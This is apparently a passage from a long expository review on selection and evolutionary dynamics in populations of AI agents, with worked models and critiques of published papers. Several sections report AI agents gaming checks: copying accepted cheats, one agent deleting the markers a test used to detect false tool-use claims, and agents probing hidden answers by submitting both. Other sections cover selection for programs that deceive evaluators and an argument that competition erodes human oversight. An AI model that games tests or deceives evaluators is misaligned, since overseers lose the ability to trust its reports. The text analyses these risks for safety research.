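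The models' weights stayed fixed and no agent replaced another, so there was no selection among agents. If we treat the solutions as the population instead, cheats left more copies than honest work. But success explains only part of the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying a visible failure would be below one half, but agents that rarely cheat alone may still copy a rejected cheat because it shows them a method. Vaid considers both this explanation and the possibility that agents treat acceptance as permission.

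Removing the agent that first cheated may not help once others have seen its work. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Turnover may slow the spread of cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. The increase depended mostly on what remained in the conversation, so replacing the agent removed most of it.

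## When does a population under selection settle into stable behaviour?

A population under selection can settle in several ways, or never settle. The outcome depends on whether a variant's fitness changes as it becomes more common, how faithfully agents pass on their traits, and how they affect the resources they depend on.

| Outcome | Condition | What still changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | One variant stays fitter than the rest, or drift removes the others, and copying is exact | Individual agents |
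| Stable coexistence | Each variant is fitter than the others when it is rare | Individual agents |
| Mutation-selection balance | Rewriting produces less fit variants as fast as selection removes them | Agents and the details of their traits |
| Stationary distribution | The rules stay constant, and chance and mutation can eventually turn any mix into any other | The mix, although the share of time spent in each mix is constant |
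| Cycles | The success of each variant makes a different one fitter | The mix, in a repeating order |
| Collapse | Agents leave fewer than one agent each, on average, for long enough | The size of the population, down to zero |

### Coexistence and the importance of the starting mix

A variant that has a constant advantage and is copied exactly usually reaches fixation. For variants to coexist, their fitness has to depend on the mix of variants in the population. Suppose agents of variant A use one tool, agents of variant B use another, and each tool slows down as more agents use it. If A's share is x, suppose A's fitness is 1.4 − 0.5x and B's is 0.8 + 0.5x. A spreads when it is rare, because its fitness is then about 1.4 and B's is about 0.8. B also spreads when it is rare, with a fitness of about 1.3 compared with about 0.9 for A. The two are equally fit, at 1.1, when A holds 60% of the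 slots, and selection restores that share after a disturbance.

When being common is an advantage, which behaviour takes over depends on the starting mix. Suppose agents exchange data in format A or format B. Two agents that both use A earn 2 each, two that both use B earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. If agents are paired at random and a share x of them use A, A's fitness is 2x and B's is 1 − x, so A takes over only if it starts with more than a third of the population. If A starts at 30%, B takes over, and mean fitness rises throughout but ends at half of what it would have been if everyone used A.

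### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The biologist John Maynard Smith developed a standard test of whether a rare newcomer can displace an established strategy. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to an agent that plays S against one that plays T. S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

Nearly all of a rare newcomer's opponents play S, so whether it spreads normally depends on how its payoff against S compares with the payoff S earns against itself. If the two are equal, it depends on the payoffs from occasional meetings with other newcomers.

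A stable strategy can leave the whole population with low payoffs. If agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma only once per pair, defection is an ESS, because defectors earn 1 from one another and a rare cooperator among them earns 0. Cooperators would earn 3 from one another, but a population of them isn't stable, because a rare defector among them earns 5. Selfish strategies similarly dominated Willis and colleagues' large public goods groups, where welfare was close to the lowest possible.

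Evolutionary stability protects a population only against rare newcomers. In the data-format example, both formats are evolutionarily stable, but an operator could move the population from B to A by switching more than a third of the agents at once. The same approach would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors earn more whatever the mix of strategies. The operator would have to change the game, for example by letting agents meet repeatedly.

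### Cycles, and why mean fitness need not rise

Fisher's theorem guarantees that mean fitness never falls only if copying is exact and each variant's fitness is constant. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent's fitness instead depends on its opponents. Let each agent's fitness be 2 plus its average payoff, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. When the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, their fitnesses are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. After one step with full replacement, the shares are 0.40, 0.315 and 0.285.

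Mean fitness is exactly 2 before and after, because every win is another agent's loss. But the mix has moved away from balance, where each variant has a third of the population. The product of the three shares, which is largest at balance, has fallen from 0.0360 to 0.0359. It falls at every step unless the mix is exactly balanced, so the population moves in ever wider cycles. In a finite population, one variant eventually dies out. If scissors dies out, paper then displaces rock and the cycling ends in fixation.

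Lower turnover makes such cycles less unstable. When the operator replaces only 10% of the agents per step, the cycle widens about a tenth as much for the same number of replacements. If a win is worth +2 and a loss still −1, small cycles shrink at 10% turnover and the mix settles at a third each. With the same payoffs, full replacement is exactly the point at which small cycles stop shrinking. Replacing many agents at once overshoots because the operator chooses parents by their success against a mix that has changed by the time their copies are running. AlphaStar's league instead addressed cycling by making agents keep playing against old opponents.

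### Mutation-selection balance

Mean fitness can also fall because copying is inexact. If variant B again has a fitness of 1.1 against 1.0 for the rest, but rewriting removes B's trait from 5% of its descendants, each B agent leaves an average of 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 agents that still have the trait. B's share rises while mean fitness is below 1.045 and falls while mean fitness is above that, so B settles at 45% of the population. If the population starts as all B, mean fitness declines from 1.1 to 1.045. If rewriting removes the trait from more than about 9% of descendants, B disappears.

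Harris gives the general solution for a finite number of variants with constant fitness. The matrix F contains the fitness of each variant, and the matrix Q contains the probability that a parent of one variant has offspring of another. Multiplying the numbers of agents of each variant by A = QF gives their numbers at the next step. If one eigenvalue of A is larger in magnitude than all the others, the proportions of the variants converge to those in the corresponding eigenvector, which further copying and mutation leave unchanged. That eigenvalue is the population's long-run growth factor, 1.045 in the example.

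Harris shows that the mix approaches this balance without oscillating if mutation is symmetric, so that a change from one variant to another is as likely as the reverse. That is a reasonable assumption for DNA but a poor one for language models, whose rewrites are biased. Strongly directional mutation can even cause cycles without any differences in fitness. If it always turned short prompts into medium ones, medium into long and long into short, the mix would cycle forever.

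Mutation also makes it an advantage to have a trait that survives small changes. Picture fitness as a landscape in which each location is a combination of traits and height is fitness. On a narrow peak, most altered copies land in poor territory, while on a broad one they are still nearly as fit as their parents. For a bell-shaped peak of height f and width s, with d traits that each change by a typical amount σ, Harris derives the long-run growth factor

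λ = f · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

With two traits and a mutation size of 0.5, a narrow peak (height 1.5, width 1) has a growth factor of 0.91 and a broad peak (height 1.2, width 5) has a growth factor of 1.09, so the population on the broad peak takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it. The result depends on mutation size, and at 0.1 the population on the narrow peak takes over instead, with a growth factor of 1.36 against 1.18 for the broad peak.

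For AI agents, a narrow peak might be a prompt that scores very well but only in its exact wording. If a language model rewrites every copy, a lower-scoring prompt that still works after rewording may do better in the long run. An operator could preserve the higher-scoring prompt by making some copies exact.

### Stationary distributions

When agents continue to mutate, fixation is temporary. Suppose two variants in the Moran process occasionally mutate into each other at equal rates, and one has a 10% advantage. A population of ten spends about 70% of its time with the better variant, while a population of 100 spends over 99.99% of its time with it. If the better variant mutates into the worse one three times as often as the reverse, the population of ten spends only 44% of its time with the better variant. An observer who checked that population once would probably find it uniform and might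 wrongly conclude that it had settled permanently.

Maria Chli, Philippe De Wilde and colleagues defined a system of software agents as stable if the probability of finding it in each possible state stops changing in the long run, a property called Chli-DeWilde stability. In *Digital Ecosystems*, De Wilde and Briscoe (2007) extended this definition to populations that evolve. They considered a network of small businesses whose computers host software services as agents. A user's request starts a population that evolves combinations of these services, and successful combinations migrate to computers where they may be useful again.

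A state in the extended definition describes every agent in the population, and a special value marks agents that have died, so the number of living agents can vary. The long-run probability of each state must exist, and the probabilities must not all be equal. De Wilde and Briscoe (2011), in *Stability of Evolving Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the theory more fully. They also define a degree of instability, the entropy of the long-run probabilities:

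δ = −Σ p·log_N(p)

N is the number of possible states. The measure, δ, is 0 if the system always ends in the same state and approaches 1 as all states become equally likely. For a system that ends in one state 70% of the time and in another 30%, δ is 0.27 if N is 10 and 0.13 if N is 100. δ therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the states.

To calculate δ, De Wilde and Briscoe grouped populations by the fitness of their best agent. Their simulated agents were lists of numbers, and fitness measured how closely a list matched a user's request. Populations began with 300 agents, and mutation altered 10% of the survivors in each generation. Across 10,000 runs, the first agent with the highest possible fitness appeared after generation 178, and every population contained one after generation 482. Continued mutation kept the agents from all becoming identical.

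| Mutation rate | Degree of instability | Best agent at generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% to 10% of the highest possible fitness |
| 10% to 60% | 0 | Highest possible fitness |
| 70% | 0.08 to 0.16 | Varies between runs |
| 80% or more | Up to nearly 0.5 | Varies between runs |

The populations without mutation count as perfectly stable although they had hardly improved, and De Wilde and Briscoe point out this difference between stability and performance. Their simulation also made stability easy, because the user's request never changed and the fitness function had no lower peaks on which a population could get stuck. They treated generation 1,000 as if it were infinitely far in the future. A population's class depended only on its best agent, so the other agents could change without affecting δ.

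The definition is also weaker than it sounds, because most finite systems with constant rules meet it if chance can take them from any state to any other. A rock-paper-scissors population with regular mutation could cycle forever and still count as stable, because random variation in the timing of the cycles makes the probability of each mix approach a constant over time. This kind of stability is still useful because, as De Wilde and Briscoe note, an operator who knows the long-run probability of each bad state can calculate the expected damage, even if nobody can prevent those states.

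### Stability conditions in The Theory of Strategic Evolution

Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, proposes much more ambitious conditions. The theory covers "strategic replicators", lineages that pursue a goal with limited resources and decide how many copies of themselves to run. Its main result starts from the same continuous-time equation for mean fitness that Baez uses:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + E

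Here E is the effect of the changing mix on the fitness values. Vallier assumes that the size of E is at most γ·Var(f), where γ is less than 1. Mean fitness then rises at a rate of at least (1 − γ)·Var(f) until all remaining variants are equally fit. This also rules out cycles, since a population whose mean fitness keeps rising cannot return to an earlier mix.

The argument depends entirely on the bound on E, which fails in some of the simplest games. In a donation game, a giver gives up c so that its partner receives b. Agents that don't give always earn c more than givers, so E = −(b/c)·Var(f). The bound therefore fails whenever b exceeds c, which is also the condition for giving to benefit the population.

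| Game | E ÷ Var(f) | Mean fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two data formats | +1 | Rises | One format takes over, possibly the worse one |
| Rock-paper-scissors, +1 and −1 | −1 | Constant | Cycles |
| Donation game, b = 2 and c = 1 | −2 | Falls | Keepers take over |

The data-format game has the same form as Vallier's first worked example, and like that example it violates the bound as written. This is only an error in how the bound is worded, because the proof holds as long as E is not too negative, so E can be positive.

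Vallier's definition of equilibrium has a more serious problem. It requires a stable distribution to be a local maximum of mean fitness, and one theorem states that every population with continuous fitness functions has at least one such distribution. The donation game is a counterexample, because keepers can invade the population of givers, which has the highest mean fitness, and the evolutionarily stable population of keepers has the lowest. Vallier reports a full computer-checked proof of the theorem, but the check covers only the formal statement given to the computer, which may differ from the printed one.

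For systems with several levels, such as lineages and the rules that govern them, Vallier adds a limit on how much the levels may disturb one another. With two levels, Vallier divides the disturbance each level receives by that level's margin of stability, 1 − γ, and requires the square root of the product of the two results to be below 1. In Vallier's example, 0.1/0.7 and 0.15/0.8 give 0.16, well within the limit, but Vallier assumes these disturbances instead of calculating them from the fitness functions. Vallier also presents the condition as necessary for stability, while the proof shows only that it is sufficient. Because the disturbances are upper bounds, a system can exceed the limit and still be stable.

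Another of the theory's laws is that populations begin to cycle when γ reaches 1. This does not hold in general, because in the donation game keepers take over without cycling at γ = 2. Vallier's formula for the onset of cycles in rock-paper-scissors also contains a parameter that does not appear in the payoff matrix. A further result is that agents with unlimited power to modify themselves can escape any stable state, but this follows almost directly from the premise that they can reach every possible state.

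The main theorem holds when an operator scores each agent separately on a fixed test. An agent's fitness then does not depend on the mix of agents, so E is zero and mean fitness rises as Vallier describes. Where agents trade, compete or share resources, anyone relying on the theorem has to measure E first.

### Market prices and self-copying machines

Competition between firms can also lead to a stable but bad outcome. In Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, each firm runs one machine, whose software divides output between copies of the machine and goods for consumers. The firm decides only how much electricity the machine gets. In an efficient economy, a machine might make one copy to replace itself and 0.5 units of consumer goods. Suppose an error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 0.4 units of goods. With the same electricity, its descendants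 increase by 10% per generation.

If buyers know exactly which software each machine runs, prices can keep the altered machines from spreading. The market can value at zero any machine with a setting above one copy. Its owner then earns nothing from the copies and still has to pay for electricity, so supplying enough for more than one copy is unprofitable. But full transparency doesn't guarantee this. If every machine has the same price as a unit of consumer goods, supply still equals demand, but firms are indifferent between producing copies and goods. Altered machines then get the normal amount of electricity and spread. Ely and Szentes prove only that some equilibrium prices keep the efficient economy stable.

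If buyers cannot tell machines apart, altered machines always get the normal amount of electricity, and the efficient economy is unstable. In the only stable outcome, each machine uses its entire output to make one copy of itself, and people consume nothing. A machine that also made consumer goods would leave less than one copy, so its lineage would die out.

Ely and Szentes consider partial transparency the most realistic case. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with a random error of at most a. The outcome without consumption is still the only stable one, however small a is. Suppose that a is 0.1 and the probability density of an error falls linearly to zero at that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives a reading outside the normal range only 0.5% of the time. Even if the market scraps every machine with an abnormal reading, this machine's descendants increase by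 about 0.5% per generation. Small alterations can spread because, as an alteration gets smaller, the chance of detection falls faster than the advantage.

The theorem does not say how fast this happens. In the example, the altered machines take about 140 generations to double. With errors a tenth as large and the same strict market, the fastest-growing alteration takes about 14,000 generations. The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies gives an abnormal reading 5% of the time, which outweighs its 1% advantage, and the proof no longer applies. The model also assumes that people cannot change the software. Better monitoring might therefore give people enough time to correct altered machines, even where prices alone would eventually fail.

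### Oscillating populations and collapse

When agents deplete the resource they live on, the size of the population can fluctuate as well as its mix. A simple rule for growth under crowding is

N′ = N + r·N·(1 − N/K)

Suppose that the carrying capacity K is 100 and the number of agents N starts at 90. With a growth rate r of 0.5, the population rises smoothly towards 100. With r = 2.3, it goes from 90 to 111, 83 and 115, and ends up alternating between about 69 and 118. When r is above about 2.57, the population can become chaotic, meaning that its sizes never repeat and tiny differences at the start lead to very different sizes later. A delay makes it easier for the population to overshoot K, for example when the number of new agents depends on last month's earnings.

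*Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model* (Stevenson, 2022) found all these patterns in simulated agents that gather resources on a grid. In one version, the agents followed fixed rules but inherited traits such as how often they reproduced and how many resources they lost at each birth. Selection favoured frequent births that each used few resources. The resulting populations had almost no reserves, their agents died young, and extinctions were common. Each lineage gained by multiplying faster than its rivals, even though fast growth made the population's size unstable.

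In another version, all agents had the same birth cost, and selection acted on short programs that determined when they looked, moved and reproduced. As the birth cost rose, populations whose agents could execute only a few instructions per turn became smaller and fluctuated more, even though higher birth costs slow growth and might be expected to stabilise them. Stevenson interprets this as oscillation or chaos, but the evidence consists of representative runs, and large fluctuations can also come from chance.

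Selection sometimes made a population more stable. In one run, a mutation replaced an instruction to reproduce with an instruction to move. The altered program reproduced less and foraged more, displaced its parent, and ended the population's chaotic pattern. A population can also have very high turnover while its size stays steady. In another run, in which births required no resources, 92% of the agents died and were replaced in each cycle while the population stayed well above the 833 agents that the resource could feed indefinitely.

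Selection can also drive a population to extinction. The invented variant G, described earlier, floods a shared tool with requests, and mean fitness falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as it takes over. If an operator fills every vacancy, the agents work less well but their number stays the same. If agents must instead pay for their own replacements and every fitness value is 0.2 lower, the population grows by 20% per step at first. Once G has taken over, the population shrinks by 10% per step until no agents are left, even though G is fitter than its rivals throughout. If the tool's slowdown depends on the number of G agents instead of their share, the decline stops once the tool is fast enough again.

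### Overloading a shared resource

A shared resource can also fail when no agents are replaced. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents, each with a small language model, decide in each round whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent rounds. If too many agents tried to use the resource, it overloaded and those that had held back won the round. Otherwise, those that had tried won. Each agent also had a tendency to follow or oppose its model's prediction, and in some versions this tendency changed with experience.

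In groups of 7, 11 and 15, diverse agents that learned overloaded the resource more often than identical agents that decided at random when it had room for fewer than about half the agents. With more room, the diverse agents almost never overloaded it. Under scarcity, however, the random agents had an advantage because Johnson set their probability of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither number. With seven agents and room for one, that setting leads to an overload in 26% of rounds.

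In the most elaborate version, agents could also join others with similar tendencies. They typically formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over, and this division was fairly stable. But when there was room for only one agent, the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. The agents that followed their predictions won 84.2% of the time, mostly by holding back while others caused an overload.

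Johnson's agents adapt and are never replaced, so these results come from learning rather than selection. Selection on the same scores would not prevent overloads either, because the scoring rewards agents for doing the opposite of the crowd and does not penalise overloads themselves. Consider a large population in which some agents always try to use the resource and others always hold back. If an operator forms random groups of seven, with room for one agent per group, and copies agents according to their wins, the population settles into a stable mix in which about 18% of agents always try. The resource then overloads in about 37% of rounds, compared with 26% for the random agents.

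## What changes when agents design their own successors?

A population can settle into a mutation-selection balance because copying errors keep restoring the variants that selection removes. That balance requires a limited set of variants and changes that later copying can undo. Neither condition is likely to hold when an agent writes its own successor, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One rewrite can replace an agent's method of planning, the agent makes the change for a purpose, and later agents build on it instead of undoing it. Earlier variants may never reappear, so the population need not settle into a fixed mix.

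Large changes also weaken the link between selection and rising fitness. If a redesign can double or halve an agent's fitness in one step, the transmission term of the Price equation can easily outweigh the selection term.

### A tree of programs

Harris models self-design as an infinite tree in which each node is a program. Branches lead from a program to the successors it may design, and each branch has a fixed probability. No path leads back to an earlier node, and even an exact copy counts as a new node. The whole population therefore moves to a new level of the tree at every generation, and no node keeps a constant share of the population.

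Programs propose their successors, and people decide how much compute those successors get. A program's fitness is the total compute its immediate successors receive, divided by the compute it had. If they together receive 1.5 times as much as it had, its fitness is 1.5.

The model does not guarantee that fitness will rise. If each program has only one possible successor and each successor is worse than the last, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness can fall to zero. A decline can also be temporary, if the worse design leads to a better one later.

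To predict which lineages last, Harris uses the lineage exponent. Let Z(s) be the compute that all of a program's descendants hold after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

or the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run. If one of two competing lineages has a larger exponent, it eventually takes over, whatever the fitness of the two founders. A program's exponent is at least as large as that of any of its descendants, because their growth counts towards its own. Exponents can therefore stay the same or fall along a line of descent, but never rise.

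### Three generations

Suppose programs A and B start with 100 units of compute each. A has a fitness of 1.5, but its successor has 1.0, and every later program in its line has 0.5. B has a fitness of 1.0, and all its descendants have 1.2.

| Generation | Compute, A's line | Compute, B's line | Share of A's line | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 1.08 |
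| 2 | 150 | 120 | 56% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 75 | 144 | 34% | 0.96 |

A's line appears to be winning after one generation, but it dies out because its lineage exponent is 0.5, compared with 1.2 for B's line. Mean fitness falls for two generations, even though people always give more compute to the fitter programs. It then rises towards 1.2, which is still below its starting value.

An operator who selects agents by their current scores can make the same mistake. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement. Its system selects by whole lineages, a practical counterpart of the lineage exponent, but it can count only the descendants that the operator has produced and tested.

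### Locked copies

The population in the example lost its best program because A never produced a copy of itself. Harris shows that a small amount of exact copying prevents this. Suppose every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If reachable fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, and almost all compute goes to programs with fitness close to that value.

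Locked copies of a program with fitness f grow by a factor of f in every generation. The locked copies of a nearly optimal program eventually outgrow everything else, because other programs either have lower fitness or keep losing at least a share η of their descendants to new locked lines.

If η is 20% in the example, mean fitness goes from 1.25 to 1.12, 0.98 and 1.12 over the three generations. It still dips, but locked copies of A now hold 25% of the compute. By generation 16 they hold 91%, and mean fitness is approaching 1.5. Locking raises the exponent of A's lineage from 0.5 to 1.5.

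A weaker condition requires that each program produce a successor at least as fit as itself with probability at least η. This guarantees a long-run average growth factor of at least η times the highest reachable fitness, which is only 0.3 in the example. Mean fitness can keep oscillating under this condition.

The upper limit on fitness is also essential. Without it, each generation may contain a new program so fit that its descendants far outnumber all earlier locked copies. If most of those descendants are useless, the share of the population with zero fitness can be close to 1 − η, even while mean fitness grows.

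High fitness does not guarantee that the programs are useful or safe. If their average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and is bounded, it converges to its value at the highest fitness. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, making such programs very rare may not be enough.

Locking also assumes that fitness is what the operator wants to preserve, but real operators have only noisy estimates of quality. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent and always continues from the version with the highest grade so far. This resembles locking, because a good version remains the parent until another gets a higher grade. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

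A lucky grade can make a worse agent the parent of all later ones. If 99 rewrites were as good as the original, and each grade had the same amount of random error, the luckiest of the 100 would score about 2.5 standard deviations too high. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that spreading the same tests over more generations need not reduce this problem, because the problem depends on the total number of candidates.

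The gains in AIDE² seem to have been real, since the final agent beat the original on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, though an intermediate version did even better on two of them. The final agent also had a rule meant to guard against lucky scores, but the rule never changed which solution the agent chose in these tests. It may therefore have spread by hitchhiking with useful changes.

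### Selection for deception

Harris applies the locking result to a case in which people give compute to capable programs and to programs that mislead their evaluators. Fitness is the sum of a capability part and a deception part. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

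For example, suppose capability can add up to 1.2 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.3. Only a program with the maximum of both can reach the highest total, 1.5. An honest program cannot exceed 1.2, so the most capable deceptive lineages outgrow the most capable honest ones by 25% per generation. This result would not necessarily follow if deception made programs worse at designing successors.

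The argument also depends on deception bringing in more compute. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how successfully it deceives anyone. If so, deception gives no selective advantage. The objection is weaker when people choose successors by talking to them or judging their demonstrations, because a misleading answer can then affect which program they run.

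### Can objective scores solve the problem?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs would then no longer gain compute by deceiving people. He acknowledges that they could still exploit flaws in the score, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

AIDE² offers some evidence that objective scores can work well. Its agents saw public scores while they worked, but selection used hidden ones, so exploiting the public scores did not directly help an agent reproduce. Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on a kind of programming task that selection had not used. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final agent did so in 12 (32%). The experiment had no neutral control, so it does not show that selection caused the fall. Claude Opus 4.7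 rewrote the agents, and it may tend to add safeguards whether or not they raise the score.

Other cases show how an automatic score can fail to measure what people want. Lo and Zhao cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop claiming to have used tools when it had not. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect the problem. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes agents that submitted both possible answers to a hidden question and compared the scores to learn which was correct. It also describes shortcuts that work on hidden test data as well as on public data, so keeping the data secret does not expose them.

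A score can mislead even without any attempt to exploit it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a series of updates can raise a benchmark score every time while true performance falls every time. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit. Its benchmark score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but makes it fail another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

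Moser and colleagues also prove that no fully automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, someone could write a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. This worst-case result does not rule out useful checks for restricted kinds of updates, and it does not apply to checks that consult people.

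Deploying an agent can change the conditions under which it earned its score. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, compared updates in simplified poker games and in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In 51 of 90 cases, none of the updates with the highest proxy scores was among the best in deployment.

Automatic safety tests may also fail to remove selection for deception. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that they can favour variants that only appear safe, because a safe agent must behave well everywhere while a deceptive one only has to pass the tests. Safety may decline for other reasons if people leave it out of the score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model it tested after training on self-generated data.

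Objective criteria can remove one reward for deceiving people, but they do not ensure that selection favours what people want. The AIDE² result suggests that hidden scores on varied tasks help. The failures suggest that operators also need separate tests that are not used to choose which agents reproduce.

### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao examine how much faster agents adapt when they can search for improvements, and what happens when the search has the wrong goal. In their model, all agents in a generation face the same conditions. Action a succeeds with probability p, and otherwise action b succeeds. An agent chooses a with an inherited probability f, and only agents whose action succeeds leave offspring.

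A lineage that always chooses the same action dies out the first time the other one succeeds. Long-run growth is highest when f equals p, so that some members succeed whatever happens. For any other f, the lineage loses growth, and the loss per generation is its growth regret:

R = p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is 0.6·ln(1.5) + 0.4·ln(0.667), or about 0.081. The lineage's typical growth factor is then about 8% lower than it could be.

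Now suppose conditions change so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already behaves in the new optimal way, while the others still have f = 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms:

- Darwinian evolution: Each lineage keeps its behaviour, and only the shares of the lineages change.
- Lamarckian evolution: Poorly adapted agents also learn, and their offspring inherit the result, much as learners in population-based training inherit trained weights. Here, learning closes 10% of the gap to the optimum per generation.
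- Agent-directed evolution: Before learning, agents also generate variants of their behaviour and keep the best one. Here, each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret shrinks | Generations until regret falls to 1% of its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |
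| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 1.43 | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow in this model mainly because well-adapted agents are rare at the start. Making them ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. If there were none, the population would never adapt without learning, because the model has no random mutation.

The ranking holds if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−R) of the gap each generation, where R is the initial regret of the poorly adapted lineage. In this example, that threshold is 7.8%. Slower learning can be worse than none, because it makes the poorly adapted lineage competitive enough to slow its replacement without quickly making it good. If learning closes 1% of the gap each generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reach the same target, compared with 145 for selection alone.

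Each additional variant brings a smaller benefit. The first adds 0.61 to the long-run rate, while the next nine together add only 0.60. The rate cannot exceed 1.60 however many variants there are, because no variant can close more than half the gap. If a single variant could close the whole gap, the benefit would grow without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of variants.

Each variant also uses resources, so only a limited number are worth generating. If a variant takes 5% of the resources of a round of learning, the number that uses the fewest resources overall is nine when a variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close half, and three when it can close a fifth. It is therefore worth generating more variants when problems are easier.

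The model probably overstates the benefit of search, because in it every variant moves in the right direction and an evaluator always identifies the best one. In the AIDE² run, by contrast, 92 of 99 rewrites did not improve on the best grade so far.

### More search for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator with the wrong target behaviour, while reproduction still depends on what really succeeds. Search and learning move the agents towards the evaluator's target. Their regret relative to that target shrinks at the same long-run rate as if the target were correct, and more variants still make it shrink faster. However, their true regret settles above zero.

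In the example, agents start at f = 0.4 and the true optimum is 0.6. The table gives results for four wrong targets. The last column gives the estimated time for selection to raise the share of well-adapted agents from one in 10,000 to half the population.

| Evaluator's target | True regret of the searching agents | Generations for selection to correct half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Rises from 0.081 to 0.192 | 48 |
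| 0.8 | Falls from 0.081 to near 0, then rises to 0.105 | 88 |
| 0.5 | Falls from 0.081 to 0.020 | 460 |
| 0.58 | Falls from 0.081 to 0.0008 | 11,000 |

Measured performance improves in all four cases. With a target of 0.8, true performance also improves at first, because the agents pass close to the optimum on their way to the target. An operator who checked true performance only early in the run would conclude that the evaluator was working. With more variants, the agents would overshoot the optimum sooner.

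Selection can correct the population because well-adapted agents leave more descendants on average, regardless of the evaluator's scores. Their advantage per generation equals the true regret of the others. For small errors, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error makes the correction take about four times as long. But agents that generate ten variants need only about four generations to get close to the wrong target.

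A small error does less harm per generation than a large one but lasts longer. By the time the well-adapted agents make up half the population, the total loss of growth is about the same for both.

This correction also requires some agents to have kept the right behaviour. A population of 100 might have no such agents, or might lose them by chance before they spread. And if the operator allocates compute according to the faulty evaluator, selection reinforces the error. An operator who stores old versions can avoid the long wait by testing them on real outcomes and restoring the best. Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation for this reason, and suggest limiting or pausing self-improvement when evaluation cannot keep up.

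## Are deployed AI agents already under natural selection?

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the rules for which agents disappeared and which left copies. Nobody writes such rules for all commercial agents. Developers retire models and release replacements, companies copy prompts that work, and customers switch to products they prefer. Both sides in the dispute over AI evolution accept that such a process can meet the minimal definition of selection. They disagree about how much control people have over it and whether it will favour agents that harm people.

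### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Safe AI from some developers would not prevent this, because less altruistic agents from other developers would outcompete it.

In support of the first premise, Hendrycks expects all three conditions for selection to hold. There will be many kinds of agent because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs and data. Some agents will spread faster than others because users adopt agents that are useful, or that only appear to be.

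People could still decide what such selection favours, but Hendrycks argues that competition weakens their control. A company that checks all of its AI's work has an expense that a less careful rival avoids. If the checks find nothing wrong for months, the company drops them. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, and later access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Each step helps the company keep up with its rivals but leaves people with less influence over which agents spread.

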